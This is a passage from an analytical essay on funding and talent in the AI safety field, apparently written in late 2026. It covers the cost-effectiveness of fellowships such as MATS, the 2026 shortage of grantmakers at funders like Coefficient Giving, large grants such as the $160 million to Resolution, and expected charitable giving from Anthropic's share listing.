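Such a comparison would still leave out the capable people who would have been hired if a fellowship's graduates had not taken the jobs. In the 2025 survey, MATS alumni often credited the programme with a stronger CV, useful contacts or a mentor's reference, all of which help someone get a job even if they don't make the person better at it. If half of the additional workers in the first example took jobs that equally good people would have filled, the real cost would be $400,000. Such displacement is a serious possibility for junior research posts, where senior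 staff had little time to supervise anyone else. It matters much less for graduates who start organisations.

### What people said drew them in

In long surveys in 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people already in the field, or likely to enter it, how they had got there. Rose, who conducted the 2020 survey, chose people whom recent programmes were likely to have influenced, and asked them for their life stories as well as their views of particular organisations.

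Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, gives results from the 2023 survey, in which 329 people named the four most important influences on their careers. The question did not offer a list of programmes. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding. The table lists the four most common answers, followed by MATS and the Atlas Fellowship for comparison:

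| Influence | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and related conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2% |

These are good reasons to think that student groups and careers advice influenced many people, and that the spending had some effect. But Open Philanthropy found some respondents through the organisations it funded, and respondents knew who was running the survey. The survey also had no information about students who joined a group and then did something else. A programme that influences 80 people out of 1,000 is much better value than one that influences 80 out of 50,000, but both would look the same in this table.

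The answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small and most Atlas Fellowship participants were too young to have careers, so the low figures for the two programmes are not evidence of failure. Bergal warned against using the results to rank programmes today. She also noted that people now more often come to AI safety without first joining effective altruism.

Several programmes can claim credit for Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that a grant from the LTFF had removed his financial excuses for not working on AI safety, and that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Philanthropists then provided its starting money. AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. If all of these were necessary, a funder who calculates the cost per success from each programme's budget alone will underestimate what Apollo cost.

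Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. To average $200,000 per additional worker, that money would have had to bring at least 750 people into the field. By McAleese's figures, the field grew by an average of about 230 people a year from 2022 to 2025, though more than that must have entered, since some left. The comparison is rough, because the field was probably growing faster by 2026 and the budget also paid for conferences, offices and videos that help people already in the field. But unless the number of people entering each year has risen several-fold, the average cost of an additional worker is probably well above the estimates for individual programmes.

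Bergal did not calculate such an average. She argued that one person who recruits an equally able friend for a whole career roughly doubles their own contribution, and that the surveys show that recruiting people is feasible. She thought many people about to be hired by research and policy organisations would do more good by starting or joining training programmes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people able to do this should consider it, but did not know how many there were.

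### Too many researchers?

Critics often say that the programmes train the wrong people. The programmes almost certainly favour researchers, given the estimate of 2,000 research fellows and 300 others for 2026, while employers were struggling to find managers and senior operations staff. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but its advertisement for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants.

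The programmes also influence what people want to do. Because most fellowships are for research, newcomers learn to see research as the normal way in, and those who would make better organisers either try to become researchers or give up. Kairos runs a fellowship for people who lead university AI safety groups, and most of its participants so far have gone into research. Critics add that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment even for non-research jobs, which gives former researchers an advantage over experienced managers from elsewhere.

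One person with long hiring experience disputed this last point. They would usually choose a former MATS participant over a business-school graduate to manage a technical team, because they could teach a researcher to manage but could not teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. This is a good argument for training future research managers through research, but it has little bearing on finance, event management or running an office.

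Research programmes have also produced some of the leaders the field wanted. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent its organisers a document on how to improve it, and has helped to lead it since late 2022. If 10 per cent of alumni did found organisations, they may matter more to the field than the other 70 per cent who entered it, since founders create jobs. But MATS attracts unusually strong applicants, and a count of founders includes people whose organisations soon closed or achieved little.

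Programmes have begun to adapt. GovAI said in its annual report for 2025 that it planned to change its training to support careers outside research and policy. Its summer 2027 fellowship in London has a track for communications, policy, operations and programme management. MATS now offers residencies of 6 to 24 months, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for up to 30 people a year who can pursue their own research with little supervision. The residencies address employers' complaints more directly than another three-month fellowship would, though they are expensive and still few.

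A commenter on Bergal's article had a different worry about research training. They expected that perhaps half of the people who started work or study in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. In reply to a similar question, Bergal said that many people, including some university students, did useful work within a year of getting involved. That makes short programmes for people who are nearly ready a safer investment than programmes for schoolchildren, which Bergal also thought were the most vulnerable to this objection.

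### Recruitment for AI companies

The other main criticism is that safety programmes train people who then do capabilities work, the field's term for helping AI companies build more powerful systems. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents (1.4 per cent) was doing such work. MATS listed three such alumni, including two who had answered too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and one of these also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator and described this work as helping safety.

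The leakage is modest, but later figures are high enough that the 1.4 per cent figure is no longer reassuring. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, were at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams. Someone at MATS has since said that its longer-term records show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, which would mean that 11 per cent of those in either kind of work are in capabilities.

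One defence of the programmes is that the safety field is small, so the same number of new researchers enlarges it proportionally more than the capabilities field. In a made-up example chosen to be unfavourable to MATS, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument works if safety depends mainly on how much safety research accompanies each advance. It is much weaker if the main danger is that AI advances too quickly, because the programme has also added 500 people who speed it up. Some critics also question what is labelled safety research, since work that makes today's models more reliable can make them easier to sell without solving the problems of far more capable ones.

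A reader of Clay's post pointed out that the destinations alone cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on what people in both groups would otherwise have done. Suppose 80 of a programme's alumni go into safety and 10 into capabilities. If a quarter of the safety group and half of the capabilities group would have done something unrelated without the programme, it adds 20 safety workers and 5 capabilities workers, a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. If all 10 in the capabilities group would have joined AI companies anyway, the programme adds nobody to capabilities and may have made those 10 more aware of the risks.

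## 2026: too few grantmakers for the money available

In 2026 several funders thought grantmakers had become scarcer than money, and that large sums were going unspent because nobody had time to decide who should get them. Karnofsky had complained of something similar in 2016, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on technical safety grants. By 2026 the sums were much larger, and many people expected Anthropic's share sale to add to them.

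In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years and was about to join a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. The estimate took him 20 minutes and he had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised it to between 70 and 90.

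The *AI safety funder bulletin*, as updated on 1 November, gives much higher numbers. Its staff counts for 13 funders add up to about 140. These are the larger funders, plus the Long-Term Future Fund:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
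| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| LTFF and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | 1 |

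The sources differ mostly because they count different people. The 75 people at Coefficient Giving include a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff, and only 43 worked on grants in AI-focused teams. Longview's 18 are about half its staff, and ten were in its AI programme. The 43 and the ten make 53, and a few people at each of the other funders would bring the total to around 70. That is a little above Hazell's range, but funders had been hiring since March, and some of the 70 probably manage or assist grant investigators.

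Together, the 13 funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. That is more than three times the 2025 total and roughly $26 million for each of those 70 people. The forecast is rough because it counts some money twice and takes Longview's figure from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

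The LTFF, which had appealed urgently for donations in 2023, made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee.

### What happened when one team tripled

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team provides the main evidence that a shortage of staff was holding back good grants. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel (2025) reported that the team had tripled in size in a year and that its grants had risen from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, and that it had therefore made about three times as many excellent grants and borderline ones alike.

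If the average value of grants held steady while spending tripled, that is strong evidence that many projects as good as the existing grantees had been going without money. A funder that had already paid for all the best projects would have had to move on to worse ones as it spent more, and the average would have fallen.

But the people who made the grants also judged them, in an article meant to recruit colleagues. By that November few of the 2025 grants could have produced results, so the judgement must have rested mostly on how promising the proposals looked. The request for proposals and better AI models had probably helped too, and Coefficient Giving had simplified its approval process, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the extra staff. The team had only three grant investigators even after it had tripled, so the result may depend a lot on the ability of one or two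 people. Coefficient Giving could test the claim better by asking outside experts to score a sample of grants from both years without telling them which year each came from.

Shortly before the request for proposals, Peter Favaloro, a member of the same team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had been limiting technical safety grants. But he added that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

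Yet within about a year the team had made more than 200 grants. Some of the new applicants had probably entered the field or formed their plans in the meantime. Others may have had no reason to write a proposal until a funder described what it wanted. Mendel said he spent most of his time getting better proposals by writing calls for them, suggesting research topics to promising people and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. A colleague thought that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in the areas he knew best, partly because nobody else could have advised applicants so well or defended unusual proposals to senior staff.

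Policy grants may have been different. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject plausibly fundable policy proposals, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to assess them properly.

### The appeal of May 2026

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on 13 May 2026. He wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he said, the money that person would have directed would usually sit in an account for another year. He added that it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and that it had just extended the deadline for the current round because of "insufficient applications".

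Muehlhauser was describing a one-year delay, so the loss from an empty post is less than the full amount left unspent. If waiting a year makes grants 20 per cent less valuable, leaving $30 million unspent is equivalent to losing $6 million. That is still far more than a grantmaker's salary, and anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would estimate a greater loss.

The most popular reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander. He could immediately name five organisations, including Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He had sometimes worked as an assessor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that if grantmaking is too difficult for part-time assessors, the fund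 is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient Giving was begging for grantmakers and good organisations were still short of money.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admired might still have a funding gap:

- It wanted more of its income to come from other funders, whose money was scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
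- It had only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving could not re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It was waiting for someone at Coefficient Giving to have time to consider a renewal or expansion.

Only the last two reasons are shortages of grantmakers. Muehlhauser did not say how common each reason was, so we can't tell from his answer how much of the gap more staff would close. The commenter Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each organisation. This would take little effort, and part-time assessors could then concentrate on good groups that were just waiting their turn.

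Muehlhauser also said that new staff, at least on his team, would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on creating new organisations, which takes much more time and knowledge than responding to applications. This is a fairly good answer to Alexander's dilemma, since part-time assessors might be good at choosing among established groups but bad at founding new ones. But it also changes the original claim, because funders did not need more full-time grantmakers before they could give money to well-known organisations.

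Later events supported Alexander on that narrower point. In September the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round recommended about $63 million in 115 grants, on the advice of twelve part-time assessors. The fund had expected to give $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the total, so some of his money reached grantees without using much of Coefficient Giving's staff time. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some assessors.

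### 1,500 applicants and a high hiring bar

Alexander also complained about the job advertisements. Hazell had once told him that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, perhaps with six or more years' experience. If so, Alexander thought, the advertisements should say this so that thousands of clever people would not waste their time applying. He had stopped encouraging friends to apply.

Muehlhauser disagreed about the need for seniority. He named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired during or soon after their studies, and said all four had directed a lot of money within 18 months. Hazell said his earlier comment had been confusing, and that experienced people were scarcer but not the only ones worth hiring. Both men thought a shortage of managers limited how many beginners Coefficient Giving could take on. Another commenter pointed out that all four had studied at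 Harvard or Oxford.

Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient Giving did not offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but would not hire anyone below a high standard, partly because managers' time was scarce. Rahman thought it should therefore hire more managers. Mendel had similarly argued in 2025 that a much lower standard would do "diffuse long-term" damage, though he admitted that his team might be making the wrong trade-off.

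The argument depends on how much good is lost by waiting. Suppose the runner-up's grants would achieve 10 per cent less than the first choice's. If the runner-up placed $30 million now, it would do as much good as $27 million placed now by the better grantmaker. If leaving the post empty for a year reduced the good done by 20 per cent, the same $30 million would be worth only $24 million, so hiring the runner-up would be better, provided that supervising them cost less than the difference. If the delay reduced it by only 5 per cent, waiting would be better. An employer who believes that delay loses a lot of value can justify leaving posts empty only if they expect the runners-up to be much worse or to risk making harmful grants.

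In late June an unsuccessful applicant posted the rejection email from Coefficient Giving, which had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction. The candidates who stood out already had meaningful experience of AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed good projects and did well in a short written test. The applicant concluded that there was no real shortage of grantmakers.

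That doesn't follow, just as it didn't in 2018, when Open Philanthropy hired five analysts from a pool with far more talent than it could use. Most of the 1,500 may have lacked the experience the email described, and some applied after Muehlhauser's appeal. The complaint about the appeal is more convincing. Readers who saw that there were too few applications couldn't have known that Coefficient Giving meant a particular kind of applicant. The number of people it hired, and how close the next candidates came, would be better evidence of whether there was a shortage than the appeal or the email. In September it had said that it was hiring aggressively, but by 15 October its careers page listed no vacancies.

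### Are there already enough grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, questioned whether grantmakers were in short supply. He extrapolated McAleese's count of the field to about 1,400 full-time workers in 2026 and assumed that there were 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after, and many of the workers are at companies or government bodies that do not need grants. Renewals for groups like MATS and Redwood should also be fairly quick.

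A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, posting as "cb", replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use, because what matters is how many people could work on AI safety if someone funded them. cb added that grantmakers also helped existing grantees with hiring and strategy, and that some grants took a lot of time because the organisation did not yet exist. Abramovitch disagreed, arguing that by this standard the number of potential workers is almost unlimited, so the field could never have enough grantmakers. He thought that at some point grantmakers with more money than good projects should do direct work themselves.

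His average also hides large differences between teams. The technical team made 200 or more grants in 2025, or about 70 for each of the three investigators it had that November, though colleagues elsewhere in Coefficient Giving often handled the non-technical side of large grants. A team with that workload could clearly use more people. The average is more informative about the field as a whole, and it suggests that a shortage of people to assess ordinary applications was at most a local problem.

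In July Aaron Scher made the most useful attempt to say when a field needs more grantmakers. He distinguished four scenarios:

| Scenario | Strong applicants | Money | What Scher thought grantmakers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many | Little | Choose carefully among applicants, which may not take many people |
| B | Many | Plenty | Fund generously, perhaps with more staff to handle the volume and avoid harmful projects |
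| C | Few | Little | Do direct work, or try to raise money |
| D | Few | Plenty | Unclear; perhaps stop hiring and move to direct work |

Scher thought the field was closest to D. In that case, hiring more people to read applications would achieve little, and the case for more grantmakers depends on whether they can create good applicants. He expected this to be very hard, as most attempts to build up a field are, and he wanted much more evidence before he would consider taking a grantmaking job. Funders might do better to spend more on ordinary training and recruitment. Kairos, for example, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of that work.

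A commenter, Jay K, thought the field might be in B, where more staff are easier to justify. He argued that funders cannot simply lower their standards and pay everyone, because donors restrict what their money can support and every grant has legal and administrative costs that barely vary with its size.

Different parts of the field probably fit different scenarios. Hazell's queue of fundable policy proposals looks like B. Favaloro's search for missed technical grants looked like D, but the response to the request for proposals looks more like B. Muehlhauser's list of important projects that nobody had applied to run is clearly D, and Coefficient Giving wanted to put most of its new staff there.

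### Creating grantees instead of waiting for them

Muehlhauser calls this work "active grantmaking". In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), he describes it as planning a project that would fill an important gap, finding a suitable founder, and persuading that person to take the money and build it. The gaps he listed included tools for verifying international AI treaties, better ways to track AI incidents, and security software to stop thieves copying advanced models. His team was hiring recruiters to look for founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral to the recruiting jobs.

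By May 2026 Muehlhauser's team had closed its open request for policy proposals to free staff for this work, which he admitted took far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewals. If creating an organisation takes as long as ten renewals, and one attempt in three succeeds, each success takes as much time as 30 renewals. That can still be worthwhile, because a good organisation often gets renewed even after a brief review, while a new one may never exist unless someone recruits its founder.

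The public evidence that active grantmaking works consists mostly of individual successes. In Mendel's example, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, to think bigger and gave them $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on checking software mathematically, and said they would probably not have aimed so high without him. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which shows that investors liked it but is little evidence of its effect on AI safety.

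80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives two more examples. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start its policy fellowship. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Coefficient Giving gave early funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Both had other job offers, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought they would probably have gone elsewhere if the decision had taken longer. A grantmaker plausibly made a difference in both cases, though the second is mainly an argument for deciding quickly. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, and its article relies on interviews with grantmakers.

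Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking, and Hazell said many of the most impressive cases were too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Answering Scher's question also requires a record of failures: how many founders grantmakers approached, how many organisations started, how many were still doing good work two years later, and how much staff time this took.

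In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a much larger effort, *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to start an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for the most ambitious plans. Coefficient Giving also pays for successful referrals of founders and is setting up a network of talent scouts.

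Tailwind is partly an attempt to do active grantmaking with less staff time. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of projects it wants but lets founders come forward and propose others. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it will not reply to everyone and will use software to remove submissions that are off topic or appear to be AI-generated. Even the first small grants are unlikely to end before mid-2027, so it is too early to use Tailwind's results to answer Scher.

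### The $160 million grant to Resolution

The grant to Resolution, a new non-profit for research on AI alignment, shows how quickly a funder can give away a very large sum when the right people ask. Resolution launched under another name in June 2026, hoping to raise $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other founders came from his team there and from Timaeus, a safety research group.

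In July Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, which its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the process took six weeks from the first conversation. $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on whether Resolution hires successfully and how much computing it needs.

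One grant was therefore slightly larger than everything the technical team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants. This weakens the idea that how much a funder can spend depends mainly on how many grantmakers it has. A few large grants to experienced teams can distribute as much money as hundreds of small ones, though they do not fund the same range of work.

The Resolution grant is weaker evidence for active grantmaking. The founders had already formed a team, written a plan and named a target sum, and neither side has said that Coefficient Giving recruited them. The condition on the last third of the money also shows that a shortage of people can persist after a very large grant. Resolution acknowledged that a lack of experienced researchers to found organisations was limiting what funders could support, and that it might make this worse by recruiting the same people. It did not plan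 to hire researchers who still needed substantial mentoring. If most of its staff come from other safety groups, part of the $160 million will pay for moving people from one safety group to another.

### Faster decisions, lower standards and regranting

Coefficient Giving's own spending shows how much more it could give by changing its procedures. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could grow later. It committed $352 million in August alone, and by September it was on course to commit over $1 billion for the year to technical safety, security and field-building, compared with $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024.

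Coefficient Giving had hired more people, but it had also shortened its investigations and cut steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It had also made most of its grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks that year. Complicated rules and small grants, as well as a shortage of grantmakers, had evidently held up some of the money.

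Faster decisions let through more bad grants if the extra time was being used to catch them. A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal cited Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked fairly terrible in hindsight. But careful investigation did not prevent that grant, and long delays do damage when a founder has to choose between a project and a job. Buhl, who had worked on starting new organisations, asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate grants less thoroughly before hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders were already doing so.

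A funder can lower its funding bar and still investigate just as carefully. In global health, Coefficient Giving lowered its required benefit in 2026 from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). It also gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which has its own staff to choose charities. AI safety has no equally clear benchmark, so a lower bar would be harder to define and for outsiders to notice. A lower bar would help organisations that already have plans for more money, but it would not produce founders for the projects on Muehlhauser's list.

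Regranting, in which outsiders choose the recipients as they did for the FTX Future Fund, comes closest to the GiveWell solution. One critic of Coefficient Giving's technical grants thought its staff mostly lacked a deep understanding of the hardest alignment problems. He sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who might do better. Many of them did not want to leave research, so a better job advertisement would not recruit them, but they would have been willing to regrant part-time.

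This approach was already growing. About 40 people could approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone Commons recruited 15 part-time evaluators for its first round and expected to direct about $45 million, up from the $15 million to $25 million it had planned. Its standard fee for evaluators is 2 per cent of the grants, so their work on the round would cost at most about $900,000. But the round was slower than planned. Recommendations were due around 23 October, and Lightcone Commons had published no results by 1 November.

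Small grants benefit most, because they take so much staff time per dollar. In September Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. By November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. Its smallest grants averaged about $3,000 and took five days to decide, while its career grants averaged about $59,000 and took 12 days. BlueDot showed that the work can be done quickly, but it is too early to know how well it chose.

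Regranting could also train future grantmakers. Peter Slattery, replying to Muehlhauser, proposed that Coefficient Giving let many more people start with very small budgets or part-time work, then give more responsibility to those who chose well. This would take a year or two to produce anyone ready for a large budget, but it would test candidates on real grants. It would also let some of the 1,500 people Coefficient Giving had just turned down gain the experience they lacked.

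## 2026: expected gifts from AI company shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its staff had promised to give away much of their stock. AI safety funders were already short of grantmakers, and since the spring some people in the field had been warning that far more money was coming.

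### What founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the pledged equity at $112 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom. A lock-up also bans early sales of most of their shares and could last until November 2027.

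Employees' gifts have more definite terms and should come sooner. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share from a newer employee. The news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion of matching shares at a share price of $95. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-for-one match. A lock-up prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027. It can last 180 days, until mid-May, but may end sooner if Anthropic reports its first-quarter results before then.

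Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The company has given no timetable for spending the fund.

Only part of this money is meant for AI safety, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much. Pollard found charities preparing for gifts to global health and animal welfare, and at least one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

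The speed of giving matters as much as the share that goes to AI safety. Suppose AI safety received a tenth of the $76 billion from employees' gifts and the match. Spread over 20 years, that $7.6 billion would be $380 million a year, about a fifth of the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Over five years, it would be $1.5 billion a year, which would nearly double the field's funding.

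### The case for preparing early

In April 2026, when a listing was only a prospect, Sophie Kim argued that advisers had to be ready before the shares could be sold. Kim expected a few thousand people to become able to give at about the same time, and many of them to want to support AI safety. The field already had too few grantmakers for its existing money. Donors who found no good advice early on would tend to put their gifts into donor-advised funds. These charitable accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose recipients later, with no deadline under American law. The accounts held over $326 billion in 2024, and more than a third of them make no grants in any given year.

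Kim also wanted some new grantmakers to work outside Coefficient Giving. The large funders mostly worried about people losing control of advanced AI. Someone more worried about the concentration of political power, or about misuse of today's models, would choose quite different grants. Kim wanted people with views of their own to advise donors independently, run their own funds or found new organisations. Beginners could help by researching neglected areas and looking for founders.

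Kim was about to launch Counterfactual Capital, an advisory service for donors, and so had an interest in the conclusion. The deadline is also less firm than the argument makes it appear. The figures for donor-advised funds cover all American donors, and most accounts do make grants each year. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, which provides such accounts to Anthropic staff, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier donors, though his business gives him a reason to say so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that he too expected more urgency, but that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

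Some of the capacity Kim wanted now exists. Coefficient Giving offered grantmaking training through a stream of the Astra fellowship, and another scheme was recruiting people who wanted mentoring as they moved into grantmaking. Matt Brooks, a software entrepreneur, is building grantmaking.ai, a public database where organisations and researchers each keep one up-to-date profile and experienced reviewers publish their favourites. He hopes a new donor with $500,000 will quickly find about 15 projects that several trusted people recommend. Manifund's *Trace* collects records of past AI safety grants from public sources. Lightcone Commons, the platform on which donors share grants, has now decided its first round. Donors don't have to commit money in advance, which suits people whose wealth changes daily but leaves the platform without a guaranteed budget.

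To test the database, Brooks and Manifund planned a round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000, totalling $1 million, and would publish all applications, reviews and decisions. Manifund lists projects ranging from customer-screening software for DNA suppliers to a civil-society effort against the concentration of power through AI. If the round went well, Brooks aimed to give away about $1 million a month. That would help many small projects, but $12 million a year is only about 3 per cent of the $380 million in the example above. A database also can't list organisations that nobody has founded, and Coefficient Giving hopes to fill that gap with Project Tailwind.

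### Is this 2022 again?

One reader of Kim's article recalled that people left well-paid jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organisations, a few months before FTX's money disappeared. The reader guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly career decisions they came to regret, and urged great caution about hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on Anthropic listing its shares. An Anthropic employee pointed out that the company had not confirmed a listing, and thought the field should prepare for one without counting on it. At the time, a prediction market put the chance of a listing within a year at about 75 per cent.

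Anthropic has since listed its shares, and in several ways this money is safer than FTX's. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, and a court is much less likely to reclaim a gift of shares that the donor really owned than one funded by fraud. FTX's money came from a few owners, whereas more than 2,500 Anthropic employees take part in the donation programme, so if some change their minds, the others can still give.

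Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, thought the field might be back in a period of loose regranting. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors in 2022, and at least one story of a regrantor choosing people they found attractive. These reports are second-hand, but they describe a danger of having people give away other people's money within a small community. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, doubted that the Future Fund's policy of keeping regrantors' names private had worked, and said Manifund names its regrantors.

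Young also thought Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of large donors, including Bankman-Fried and its own funders, Moskovitz and Tuna. The investigations would have been awkward, but they would have cost far less than the collapse did. Chen thought the worst errors of the period were things people failed to do, which fits Young's example.

The expected money is already changing what funders do, as it did in 2021. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to growing AI wealth. Spending faster makes sense if other donors are about to arrive, but if they don't, Coefficient Giving will have spent money in 2026 that it could have used later.

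### Thousands of donors, one share price

The founders' pledges stayed at 80 per cent, but their value rose from $37.8 billion in spring to nearly $80 billion by October and $112 billion in November. The October figure is based on the latest private price and comes from *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

The price has also moved a great deal since the listing. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and fell below the offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. By 4 December, according to another Fortune article, they were about 45 per cent above it. Canelakes gives the combined value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' gifts and the match at the first two prices below, and Pollard gives the founders' figure at the offer price. The other figures assume that the number of shares stays the same:

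| Share price | Fund, employees' gifts and match | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64, on 23 November | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| About $120, on 4 December | $198 billion | $162 billion |
| $17, or 80 per cent below the offer | $27 billion | $22 billion |

The last row is based on a question from Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). In October, before a meeting on AI safety strategy, he asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent, who was generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low". Claude had given this person an estimate of 10 per cent, and they would have guessed higher.

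That is a reasonable guess. Todd warned of such a fall in *AI stocks could crash* (2024). Options prices at the time implied that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia swung by about 60 per cent a year, which gave them roughly a 15 per cent chance of losing more than half their value in a year. The same volatility implies a 6 or 7 per cent chance that a share will be down at least 80 per cent after two years, and a higher chance that it will fall that far at some point in those two years. A newly listed AI company could easily be more volatile than Nvidia.

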